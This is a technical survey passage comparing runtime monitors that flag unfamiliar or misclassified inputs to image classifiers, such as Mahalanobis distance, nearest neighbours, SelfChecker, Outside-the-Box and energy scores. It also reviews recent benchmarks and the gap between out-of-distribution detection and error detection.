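*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) takes features from a network separate from the classifier, such as a large pretrained model. It compares a one-class SVM with three other ways of modelling those features: their similarity to the training examples, a mixture of Gaussian distributions, and a normalizing flow, which is a neural network that estimates how probable the features are. A separate network may respond to changes in brightness that the classifier has learned to ignore. But the monitor has no access to the classifier's own features, so it can't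 detect whether fog has affected the classifier.

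## Other detectors that read internal features

A one-class SVM is one way to describe a network's normal internal features. Other detectors measure how far an image's features lie from those of training images, estimate how common such features are, record the range of each neuron's activations, or compare the classes predicted from different layers. In the formulas below, $h$ is the image's features at the layer the detector reads.

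### Distance to the average of each class

In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed a detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from an average relative to how much the data vary in that direction. The detector stores the average features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. The score is the distance to the nearest class average:

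$$M(x) = \min_c \sqrt{(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)}$$

Suppose a layer has two features, each with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.9, so they usually rise together. If a class average lies at (0, 0), the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at the same Euclidean distance from it. Their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47. The second is larger because normal images seldom have one feature above average and the other below.

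The method assumes that each class forms an ellipse-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues point out that deep features may not fit this assumption. A developer also needs many images to estimate $\Sigma$, because with 1,280 features the matrix has about 820,000 distinct entries. Developers therefore often use a shrinkage estimate, which pulls the matrix towards a simpler one. *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* (2026) uses such an estimate for readings from machines.

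A Mahalanobis detector can compare an image with only its predicted class, as Deep Validation does. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) does this for microscope images of tissue. It sets a separate threshold for each class, chosen to accept 99% of the images with that predicted label. With a single threshold, most false alarms would come from the classes whose features vary most.

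A later version, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a second distance:

$$R(x) = \min_c \left( M_c(x)^2 - M_0(x)^2 \right)$$

Here $M_c$ is the distance to class $c$, and $M_0$ is the distance to the average of all the training images, computed with a covariance matrix that ignores the classes. If an image is odd in a way unrelated to its class, both distances grow and the difference may hardly change. Subtracting $M_0$ should help detect novel classes, but it might also cancel part of the evidence of fog.

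### Distance to the nearest training images

A nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It keeps the features of the training images and scores a new image by its distance to the $k$-th closest:

$$N(x) = \lVert h - h_{(k)} \rVert$$

Developers usually scale every feature vector to length 1 first. A larger $k$ prevents one strange training image from making everything near it look normal.

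A nearest-neighbour detector needs much more storage than a Mahalanobis detector. For ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, storing 2,048 features per image at four bytes each takes about 10.5 gigabytes, while the averages and covariance matrix of a Mahalanobis detector take about 25 megabytes. A search index makes it faster to find neighbours, but the developer has to update it whenever the reference images change.

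Surprise adequacy also uses nearest neighbours. Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed it in 2019 to measure how much a test set adds to the training data. The version based on distance takes the nearest training image $x_a$ in the predicted class, then finds the training image $x_b$ from another class that is nearest to $x_a$:

$$\text{DSA}(x) = \frac{\lVert h(x) - h(x_a) \rVert}{\lVert h(x_a) - h(x_b) \rVert}$$

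A high value means that the image is far from its own class, compared with the gap between that class and the next one.

Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Data Description and Detection*, adapted this score to corner cases in three ways. Their first version measures the bottom distance from the new image instead of from $x_a$:

$$\text{DSA}_1(x) = \frac{\lVert h(x) - h(x_a) \rVert}{\lVert h(x) - h(x_b) \rVert}$$

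with $x_b$ now the image from another class that is nearest to $x$. The other two keep this form but replace $x_a$ and $x_b$ with averages, because a corner case may happen to have a near-twin in the training set, which would make the top distance almost zero. $\text{DSA}_2$ uses the centres of the two classes. $\text{DSA}_3$ uses the centres of small neighbourhoods around $x_a$ and $x_b$.

In an invented example of this effect, each image has one feature. The training images in class A have values of 0, 1, 2 and 5, those in class B have values of 7, 8 and 9, and each neighbourhood contains two images.

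| New image | Predicted class | DSA | DSA₁ | DSA₂ | DSA₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (ordinary) | A | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 5.1 (next to the odd image at 5) | A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.07 | 0.67 |
| 100 (unlike anything in training) | B | 22.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The versions that use averages detect the image at 5.1, which the original score barely detects. But all three adapted scores stay close to 1 for the image at 100, because a very distant image is about equally far from both classes. The adapted scores work better for images near the boundary between two classes than for images unlike either class.

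Ouyang and colleagues define a corner case as an image that a small perturbation can push into the wrong class. In their tests on handwritten digits and industrial data, $\text{DSA}_3$ did somewhat better than the others they tested. They measured recall on misclassified images, which a low enough threshold can always raise to 100%.

### Letting each layer vote

Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, built a monitor called SelfChecker on the observation that a network sometimes reaches the right answer in a hidden layer and then changes it. For every class and layer, SelfChecker fits a kernel density estimate to the training features. With $n_c$ training images in class $c$, $d$ features and a kernel of width $b$, the density at layer $\ell$ is

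$$\hat{p}_{\ell,c}(h) = \frac{1}{n_c b^d} \sum_{i=1}^{n_c} K\!\left(\frac{h - h_i}{b}\right)$$

where $K$ is a Gaussian curve. In operation, the monitor then works as follows:

1. At each selected layer, find the class with the highest density. This is the layer's vote.
2. Count the votes that differ from the network's prediction, and raise a provisional alarm if at least half do.
3. Work out which class the layers suggest instead, giving more weight to mistakes that were common on validation images.
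4. Cancel the alarm if the suggestion matches the prediction after all. If there was no alarm but the suggestion differs, raise one.

In one example, a network labelled a handwritten 6 as a 1. The classes inferred from its three convolutional layers were 1, 6 and 6, so the monitor would raise an alarm and suggest 6.

SelfChecker chooses the layers separately for each class by trying every combination on validation images. There are 255 combinations for a network with 8 layers and more than a million for one with 20. For VGG-16 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes, the selected layers caught 51% of wrong predictions without step 4, compared with 33% when all the layers were used. Step 4 mainly reduces false alarms. For a ResNet on the same pictures, it cut them from 3.5% to 1.0% of correct predictions, while recall fell from 55% to 52%.

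Dissector, which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *DISSECTOR*, also compares layers but uses probabilities instead of densities. It trains a small classifier on each of several hidden layers, much as NIC does. The idea is that a network should grow steadily more confident about an image it can handle, while an image beyond its abilities produces confused guesses along the way. At each layer, Dissector compares the probability of the final prediction $\hat{y}$ with that of its strongest rival, then takes a weighted average in which later layers usually count more:

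$$v_\ell = \frac{p_\ell(\hat{y})}{p_\ell(\hat{y}) + \max_{c \neq \hat{y}} p_\ell(c)}, \qquad V(x) = \frac{\sum_\ell w_\ell v_\ell}{\sum_\ell w_\ell}$$

Suppose that three layers give "stop" probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and give the most likely other class 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05. With layer weights of 1, 2 and 3, the score is 0.82. Now suppose that the network labels a foggy sign "speed limit". The layers give that label probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and give the most likely other class 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. With the same weights, the score is 0.51.

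Wang and colleagues report that Dissector has an average AUC of 0.8935 and adds 3.3 to 5.8 milliseconds per image. Xiao and colleagues measured about 50 milliseconds because they included the time needed to compute the probabilities at each layer. Their figure is closer to what a user would experience, since Dissector can't work without those probabilities.

The next table gives averages from Xiao and colleagues' tests on ten combinations of network and dataset. The other three monitors' average false alarm rates and the times in the last two rows are calculated from their individual results. ConfidNet is a second network that learns to estimate the probability of the correct class.

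| Monitor | Wrong predictions caught | False alarm rate | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 60.56% | 2.04% | 35 ms |
| Dissector | 60.13% | 7.7% | 50 ms |
| ConfidNet | 54.30% | 4.0% | 1 ms |
| SelfOracle | 10.65% | 5.3% | 1 ms |

SelfChecker's advantage over Dissector is that it raises fewer false alarms. Its recall ranged from 42% on Fashion-MNIST to 84% on CIFAR-100. SelfOracle did badly, but it was designed for driving videos and did much better on them, catching 77% and 81% of the anomalies for two steering networks. SelfChecker caught 99% and 93%, but took more than 60 milliseconds per check.

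These results provide little evidence about corner cases. The pictures in the ten classification tests came from the same source as the training images, and SelfChecker assumes that runtime inputs will too. The comparison also leaves out a simple threshold on softmax confidence. Xiao and colleagues reject such a threshold because 63% of one network's wrong predictions had confidence above 80%. But if nearly all its right predictions had confidence above 99%, a threshold at 99% would still work well.

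The suggested labels were less useful than the alarms. The labels raised accuracy by about 0.14 percentage points on ten-class datasets but lowered it by about 0.65 points on CIFAR-100, which had only 100 validation images per class.

*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) replicated SelfChecker's experiment on the only network in its public files and got similar results. SelfChecker caught 64% of wrong predictions on CIFAR-10, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. Preparing the monitor took 32 minutes and about 40 gigabytes of memory, a lot for a network with 2.9 million parameters.

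In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues extend SelfChecker with a GAN and call the result SelfChecker++. When an image triggers an alarm, the GAN replaces it with a similar one that looks more like the training data, and the classifier labels the replacement. In their example, a crooked 7 becomes a neater 7. As with SINVAD, the replacement may show a different digit from the original.

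SelfChecker++ caught 63.10% of wrong predictions on average, with false alarms on 5.77% of correct ones. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of images, about 37% of SelfChecker++'s alarms would be correct at these rates, compared with about 61% of SelfChecker's at its own average rates. The two detectors' averages cover slightly different sets of networks, but SelfChecker++'s extra detections still don't seem worth the added false alarms unless the user also needs protection against adversarial examples, 70% of which it detected.

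### Ranges and rules

Outside-the-Box, a monitor from 2020, groups the training images of each class into clusters by their features at one fully connected layer. For each cluster, it stores only the lowest and highest value of every neuron, and these ranges form a box. The monitor raises an alarm if a new image's features fall outside every box for the predicted class.

For example, a cluster of stop signs might have values from 0.2 to 0.9 for one neuron and from 1.0 to 1.5 for another. The monitor would accept an image with values of 0.5 and 1.2. It would flag one with values of 0.5 and 1.7, unless another box for stop signs contained those values. The check is fast, and an engineer can see which neuron caused the alarm. When new training images arrive, the developer can often just widen a box.

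A strict box, which requires every neuron to stay within its recorded range, tends to raise too many false alarms in a layer with many neurons. If a cluster has 500 training images, a new normal image has about a 0.4% chance of falling outside the recorded range of a given neuron. With 512 independent neurons, about 87% of normal images would fall outside the range of at least one. Real neurons are not independent, so the true share would be lower.

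Yahiaoui and colleagues replace the yes-or-no decision with a count. Their score is the number of values outside their range, taken for the box that fits best:

$$S(x) = \min_{\text{boxes of } \hat{y}} \; \sum_j \mathbf{1}\left[ h_j < L_j \text{ or } h_j > U_j \right]$$

In the example with 512 neurons, a normal image would fall outside about two ranges on average, so a threshold of ten would cause very few false alarms. The method also extends the boxes to convolutional layers. For each channel, it records the lowest and highest values and the share of positions where the channel is active, which avoids false alarms when an object merely moves across the picture. But a box doesn't record which values occur together, so in the earlier example with two correlated features, the unusual point (1, −1) could lie well inside the box.

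Prophecy learns combinations of conditions instead. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe the current version of this tool, which first appeared in 2019. It runs images through the network, records the neurons' values at a layer, and trains a decision tree to predict something about the output, such as the label or whether the label is right. Each path through the tree becomes a rule:

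$$h_3 > 0.7 \;\text{ and }\; h_8 \le 5.2 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the prediction is correct}$$

When used as a monitor, Prophecy marks each new prediction as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The 2025 version evaluates the tree directly instead of searching through a list of rules, which cut checking time by about 70% on average.

A separate program can sometimes prove that a rule holds for all pixel and neuron values within given limits. For a small digit classifier, it proved a rule for the label 5 in 15 seconds. For a rule about the label 2, it excluded six of the nine other labels and ran out of time on the other three. Such a proof guarantees only which label the network will output, and that label may still be wrong for the picture.

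Rules about mistakes are harder to learn, because a well-trained network makes few mistakes on its training images. In Pinconschi and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, Prophecy caught only 5% of wrong predictions. When they trained it on equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, it caught 74% but also flagged 18% of the right ones.

Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP, using 497 pictures of cars and trucks, with 263,168 neuron values for each. With so many values to choose from, a decision tree can easily find a few that separate the training pictures by chance, which may have happened here. One rule for predicting mistakes, which used three neurons, was right every time in training. On new pictures, only 36% of those that matched the rule were misclassified, and the rule found only 8% of the mistakes.

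### Learning from known failures

Prophecy's rules for mistakes require examples of mistakes, and a supervised detector relies on such examples entirely. In *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, Gorbett and Blanchard trained a two-class linear SVM to separate images that the network handled correctly from four kinds of failure: corrupted images, unfamiliar images, adversarial examples and plain misclassifications. Its inputs are the last hidden layer's features and the sorted softmax probabilities, a total of 2,058 numbers for their CIFAR-10 network. The SVM gives each number a fixed weight, so a check takes almost no time.

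On all the failures together, the detector's AUC was 0.969 for CIFAR-10 and 0.941 for ImageNet, compared with 0.925 and 0.881 for softmax confidence. Gorbett and Blanchard also tested the detector with one kind of failure left out of the training data. The table shows the AUC on CIFAR-10. FGSM is a simple adversarial attack.

| Failure | Softmax confidence | SVM trained on this kind | SVM trained only on other kinds |
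|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.954 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Corrupted images | 0.945 | 0.982 | 0.952 |
| FGSM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.822 |
| Misclassified test images | 0.930 | 0.939 | 0.863 |

The SVM lost most of its advantage on kinds of failure it had not been trained on. When plain misclassifications were the new kind, it did clearly worse than softmax confidence, which needs no training. Supervised detectors are a sensible choice for faults that engineers have already seen, such as a camera that often fogs up.

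### Detectors that use only the output

The simplest detectors use only the network's final scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline from 2017 flags an image if its highest softmax probability is low. ODIN, from 2018, adds two steps. It divides the scores by a temperature $T$, often a large number, before applying softmax:

$$p_k(x; T) = \frac{e^{z_k / T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j / T}}$$

It then changes every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the highest probability, and runs the network again. This tends to raise the probability more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between their probabilities.

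Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Uniform Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, object that choosing $\varepsilon$ for ODIN requires unfamiliar images, which a developer doesn't have in advance. Their detector resembles Deep Validation reduced to two layers, with one support vector data description per class at a hidden layer and another at the layer of final scores. It never alters the image, but they still use unfamiliar images to choose the hidden layer.

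The energy score, from 2020, uses the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k / T}$$

A lower energy means that an image looks more familiar. Softmax gives the same probabilities for the scores 5, 1 and 0 as for −5, −9 and −10, but with $T = 1$ their energies are −5.02 and +4.98. Energy can therefore flag an image that provides little evidence for any class. It doesn't help with an image whose features are abnormally large. Doubling the first set of scores to 10, 2 and 0 lowers the energy to −10.0, which makes the image look even more familiar. A Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour detector could detect such features because it measures their distance from the training data.

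### The methods side by side

The table includes Deep Validation for comparison. Every method also needs some normal images to set its threshold. The last column is based on how each method works, not on a shared test.

| Detector | Other data needed | Layers read | Cost per image | Corner cases suited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Validation | Labelled training images | All | Comparisons with support vectors at every layer | Shifts that disturb several layers |
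| Mahalanobis | Training images, usually labelled | Usually one late layer | One distance per class | Novel classes |
| Nearest neighbours | Stored features of training images | Usually one late layer | A search through stored features | Novel classes, when normal data have an irregular shape |
| Surprise adequacy | Stored features and labels | One or more chosen layers | Two searches | Images between two classes |
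| SelfChecker | Labelled training and validation images | Selected for each class | About 35 ms | Known objects that late layers mislabel |
| Outside-the-Box | Labelled training images | One fully connected layer | A range check per neuron | Extreme features, perhaps from glare |
| Prophecy | Right and wrong predictions | Layers near the output | One path through a tree per layer | Mistakes that follow a repeated pattern |
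| Dissector | Labelled images for the small classifiers | Several | 3–6 ms, or 50 ms with the probabilities | Images on which layers disagree |
| Linear SVM | Examples of failures | Last hidden layer and softmax | One weighted sum | Faults already seen |
| Softmax confidence | None | Output | Almost none | Images between two classes |
| ODIN | Unfamiliar images for tuning | Output | A gradient and a second run | Novel classes |
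| Energy | None | Output | Almost none | Images with little evidence for any class |

The times were measured on different computers and networks, so only large differences mean much. A car that processes 30 pictures a second has about 33 milliseconds for each, so a check that takes 35 milliseconds is slightly too slow unless several checks run in parallel.

### Benchmarks since 2025

The test results above from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. Most come from small networks trained on CIFAR-10 or handwritten digits. Recent benchmarks use ImageNet classifiers, or take features from large pretrained vision models such as CLIP and the DINO series, which was trained on unlabelled images.

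The Mahalanobis distance has done well in these tests, partly because of a simple correction. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) scales each feature vector to length 1 before computing the distance. Across 44 ImageNet models, this consistently improved on the ordinary distance and beat the nearest-neighbour method. It also improved the relative Mahalanobis distance for 39 of the 44 models. The strongest alternative was ViM, which combines the features with the final scores and was slightly better for certain models.

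*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) compared the ordinary and relative distances across many pretrained models, with ImageNet as the familiar data. The relative distance was usually better, especially for models that weren't fine-tuned on ImageNet. Those models' features also capture a lot of variation unrelated to ImageNet's classes, and the subtraction may remove some of it.

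Better features can also make class labels unnecessary. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) fits a Mahalanobis detector to features from different DINO models without using class labels, and tests it on nine pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets.

| Model | Average AUC | Lowest AUC of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv1, base size | 0.961 | 0.761 |
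| DINOv2, base size | 0.975 | 0.829 |
| DINOv3, small | 0.984 | 0.864 |
| DINOv3, base size | 0.990 | 0.923 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.994 | 0.970 |

Newer and larger models did better, and almost all of the gain came from two difficult pairs. On the other seven, even the oldest model had an AUC of at least 0.997. Those seven are too easy to show which detector is best, and a high score on them is weak evidence that a detector would recognize light fog on a familiar road.

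*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports results for two detectors with ImageNet as the familiar data. One uses nearest neighbours on DINOv2 features. The other, MCM, compares CLIP's features for a picture with those for the name of every class. Over four unfamiliar datasets, nearest neighbours had an average AUC of 0.922 and MCM had 0.908. At the commonly used threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, nearest neighbours missed 28% of the unfamiliar ones and MCM missed 43%. MCM did better on the scenes of the SUN dataset, where it missed 38% and nearest neighbours missed 43%.

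One-class SVMs have become less prominent in this work. Yahiaoui and colleagues' review of distance-based detectors covers Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and boxes, but not one-class SVMs, and the main competing methods in *Mahalanobis++* are nearest-neighbour methods and ViM. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* does include a one-class SVM in its tests of four pretrained models on 12 driving datasets. It concludes that modelling the density of pretrained features works better than existing detectors, which supports this general approach more than the SVM in particular.

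That benchmark also includes a much simpler method, which measures the average cosine similarity between a new image's features and those of every training image:

$$c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{h \cdot h_i}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert h_i \rVert}$$

A faster version compares the image only with the average of the training features. If every feature vector has length 1, the two versions rank images identically, so storing all the training features brings no benefit.

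One-class SVMs may still be competitive where normal features form an irregular shape and the developer can't store every training image. But the developer has to tune their kernel width, and little recent evidence supports choosing them over a normalised Mahalanobis distance. Their flexible boundary helps less when the features already group similar images together.

The choice of features can matter far more than the choice of score. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested detectors of unusual events in surveillance video on three datasets, using features from four pretrained models. When the normal training frames and the test frames came from the same dataset, a nearest-neighbour detector had an average AUC of 0.707 and a Mahalanobis detector had 0.704. When they came from different datasets, the averages fell to chance level, at 0.505 and 0.497, and the worst results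 were 0.374 and 0.354. The two detectors work very differently, so both probably failed because the features mostly describe the scene itself. A one-class SVM on the same features would probably have failed too, and a developer who moves a monitor to a new camera will probably need to collect new normal images and refit it.

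## Whether flagging unfamiliar inputs catches the classifier's errors

Researchers test most detectors on how well they separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The operator of a classifier usually wants something else, which is to know when a label is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call this second task out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection. If $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer for input $x$, the scope of a classifier $f$ is the set of inputs on which it is right:

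$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

A perfect monitor accepts the inputs in the network's scope and flags all others. Retraining the network changes its scope, but not whether an image is in-distribution, which depends only on where the data came from. Developers can use the same detector, fitted the same way, to flag either out-of-scope or out-of-distribution images. When they score the detector, they count different images as bad for each task.

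### Four combinations

An image can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the classifier can be right or wrong about it. The table shows what happens in each case if the monitor is a perfect OOD detector.

| | Classifier is right | Classifier is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | Accepted, correctly | Accepted, so the error gets through |
| Unfamiliar image | Flagged, so a good answer is lost | Flagged, correctly |

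Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier was trained on daylight photographs. If it labels a long-haired cat in daylight "dog", the OOD detector misses the error because the picture resembles the training data. If it correctly labels a cat at dusk, the detector raises a false alarm because the lighting is unfamiliar. The rarer these two cases are, the more useful the detector is.

Flagging an input from a novel class can't be a false alarm, because none of the classifier's labels is right for it. But flagging unfamiliar inputs still misses the classifier's mistakes on familiar cats and dogs.

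### Where unfamiliarity begins

To illustrate how hard OOD is to define, Guérin and colleagues brighten the CIFAR-10 test images in steps. The table gives a ResNet-34's accuracy at each step. The last column is the share of alarms that would be true if a monitor flagged every image at that brightness.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy | True alarms if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.937 | 6% |
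| 2 | 0.804 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.552 | 45% |
| 4 | 0.379 | 62% |

If images count as out-of-distribution (OOD) from a brightness factor of 2, four in five alarms will be false. If the threshold is 4, the monitor will accept images at a factor of 3, where the classifier is wrong almost half the time. The images alone don't show where the threshold should be, so an experimenter building a test set of "bright" images has to pick a factor, and that choice largely determines how useful an OOD detector will appear.

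The training data do not determine which images are unfamiliar either. Guérin and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that new images, even ordinary test images, almost never lie within the region that the training images span, because the space has so many dimensions. Asking people which images look unfamiliar does not help much, since an image that is hard for a person may be easy for the network.

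In one unambiguous definition, from Guérin and colleagues, a set of images is OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. If that level is 0.75, the images at factor 2 are in-distribution and those at factor 3 are OOD. This definition could help an operator notice that conditions have worsened over the past hour, but it doesn't determine whether a single image is OOD.

Guérin and colleagues prefer OMS detection partly for its clearer definition, but it still needs a correct label for each image, and at high brightness some images hardly have one. They ask whether one washed-out dog in their series is still a dog. OMS detection therefore has the same test-oracle problem as generated images.

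### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

To find out how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues took three familiar datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three of the nine contained novel classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the test images, and three contained adversarial examples. With two networks, a DenseNet and a ResNet, the 27 sets gave 54 tests. (Detectors that do well on natural corner cases may not withstand an attacker who knows how they work.)

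They then simulated a perfect OOD detector, which is easy because the experimenter knows which set each image came from. In the 18 tests with novel classes, the detector's median recall for the classifier's errors was below 0.93, so it missed more than 7% of them in at least half of the tests. Recall was lower for altered images and adversarial examples. Precision fell too, because the classifiers labeled many of those images correctly.

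The result needs no particular detector, and it follows from simple arithmetic. Let $\pi$ be the share of images that are OOD, and let $e_{\text{in}}$ and $e_{\text{out}}$ be the classifier's error rates on familiar and OOD images. A perfect OOD detector then has

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\pi\, e_{\text{out}}}{\pi\, e_{\text{out}} + (1-\pi)\, e_{\text{in}}}, \qquad \text{precision} = e_{\text{out}}$$

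Take the ResNet-34 above, with an error rate of 6.3% on familiar images:

| OOD images | Share of all images | Recall for errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness factor 2 | 50% | 76% | 20% |
| Brightness factor 3 | 50% | 88% | 45% |
| Novel classes | 50% | 94% | 100% |
| Novel classes | 1% | 14% | 100% |

The last row is closer to normal use than the experiment was. When novel objects are rare, nearly all of a classifier's errors are ordinary mistakes on familiar images, so even a perfect novelty detector catches only about one in seven errors. The 7% figure therefore depends on how many OOD images the experiment included, and it might be much higher in normal use. A more accurate classifier would raise the detector's recall because it would make fewer ordinary mistakes.

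### Choosing between real monitors

A researcher might still use OOD tests to compare monitors, assuming that the best OOD detector also catches errors best. Guérin and colleagues tested this assumption with six monitors: the Mahalanobis distance, Outside-the-Box, softmax confidence, the energy score, and the last two each combined with ReAct, which clips the largest values in the last hidden layer. They compared every pair of monitors over the 54 tests, once for OOD detection and once for OMS detection.

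Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall when the monitors were tested on catching the classifier's errors, but it did not stand out when they were tested on detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The benefit of ReAct was also clearer in the error tests. A developer who wanted to miss as few errors as possible could therefore have rejected the most suitable monitor because of its OOD results.

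Outside-the-Box needs no threshold. For the other five monitors, Guérin and colleagues used the threshold that best balanced precision and recall on the test data. A developer could not do this without labelled failures, so these five probably look somewhat better in the test than they would in use.

### Fitting the monitor only to correct predictions

The choice of goal also affects how a developer should prepare a monitor. Every training image is a valid example for a monitor meant to recognise the training distribution, but training images that the network misclassifies are bad examples for a monitor meant to recognise inputs the network handles correctly.

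The ResNet-34 misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, or about 0.25%. But when Guérin and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions, the misclassified images often lay far from the rest of their class. A box that includes them must be much larger, so it also accepts many features that no correctly classified image produces.

They ran a simple version of Outside-the-Box, with one box per class, on all 54 tests. Leaving out the misclassified training images raised its average recall for errors from 0.75 to 0.77, a small gain that was consistent across the tests. Average precision fell so slightly that it still rounded to 0.68, but this drop was also consistent enough to be statistically significant.

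Deep Validation already includes this step. It might help less there than in Outside-the-Box, because a single extreme image can stretch a box, whereas a one-class SVM can leave up to a fraction $\nu$ of its training examples outside the boundary. Guérin and colleagues tested it only on Outside-the-Box. It takes almost no extra effort, so a developer has little reason to skip it.

### Three monitors with results near chance

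Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, ran a wider test with worse results. They built 79 benchmark datasets from German traffic signs, Belgian traffic signs and CIFAR-10, covering novel classes, noise, severe sensor failures, shifts such as snow and rotation, and adversarial examples. They tested three monitors, one of each main type. ALOOC relies on reconstructing the input image, Outside-the-Box on the network's hidden features, and ODIN on the network's output.

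Their main score was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). With $TP$ and $FP$ for the numbers of true and false alarms, and $TN$ and $FN$ for the numbers of images that the monitor rightly and wrongly accepts,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{A\,(n - A)\,B\,(n - B)}}$$

where $A$ is the number of alarms, $B$ is the number of OOD images and $n$ is the total number of images.

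The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 if the monitor is always right, −1 if it is always wrong, and 0 if its alarms are unrelated to the kind of image. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 images are out-of-distribution (OOD) and a monitor flags 90% of the images at random. On average, it will raise 720 true alarms and 180 false ones, accept 20 familiar images and miss 80 OOD ones. Its precision of 80% and recall of 90% look good, but its MCC is zero because the numerator, 720 × 20 − 180 × 80, is zero.

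The table gives the MCC for OOD detection in some of the tests. "Heavy" is the strongest of five levels.

| Familiar images | OOD images | ALOOC | Outside-the-Box | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs | Belgian signs | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| German signs | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | German signs | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| German signs | Heavy snow | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | Heavy snow | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
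| German signs | Heavy fog | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Heavy fog | 0.47 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

Most values are close to zero. ALOOC did well on snow-covered German signs but worse than chance on the same signs in fog, so a monitor that works in one kind of bad weather may fail in another. Across all 79 datasets, no monitor was significantly better than the others. The Belgian test may be unfair, because many Belgian signs look like German ones and arguably belong to familiar classes.

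These scores measure OOD detection, so a monitor scored lower if it ignored harmless snow. Ferreira and colleagues also measured how each monitor affected the classifier's answers on familiar images, by cancelling its label after every alarm. For German signs, the MCC of the answers fell from 0.96 without a monitor to between 0.50 and 0.64 with one. For CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.74 to between 0.53 and 0.64. Some loss is expected on familiar images because there are few errors to catch, but the monitors cancelled far more right answers than wrong ones.

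The monitors were also slow compared with the classifier. On a laptop processor, ALOOC took about 222 milliseconds to check an image, Outside-the-Box 53 and ODIN 25, while the classifier took between 1 and 7. ALOOC used 99 megabytes of memory to monitor the 43 German classes, Outside-the-Box 6.4 and ODIN 1.5, compared with between 2 and 4 for the classifier.

The classifier was a LeNet, an old and very small design with about 100,000 parameters. The monitors took up about 96% of the running time, but their share would be lower with a large network. Using a small network may also have hurt detection, because its features are less informative.

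The thresholds are a more serious limitation. Ferreira and colleagues set their own because the original papers gave none that could be used without OOD images. For ALOOC they used the average reconstruction error of each class, which will flag close to half of the normal images unless a few have very large errors. For ODIN they used the lowest confidence on any training image, which is a very lax threshold if even one training image has unusually low confidence. The scores could therefore still contain information even if the MCC at these thresholds is near zero.

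Their choice was still realistic, since a developer can't tune on future failures either. The study is best read as a warning about monitors installed without careful tuning. It is weak evidence about what a well-tuned monitor on a modern network could do.

### How far plain confidence gets

Other researchers call OMS detection "failure detection". In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared methods from four research fields on images with corruptions, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and novel classes. None beat plain softmax confidence across the whole range. On photographs of unfamiliar subtypes of known animals and objects, for example, the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds, was 10.5% with softmax confidence and 15.9% with the Mahalanobis distance. The methods designed for OOD detection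 were best only when the novel classes came from very different pictures, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

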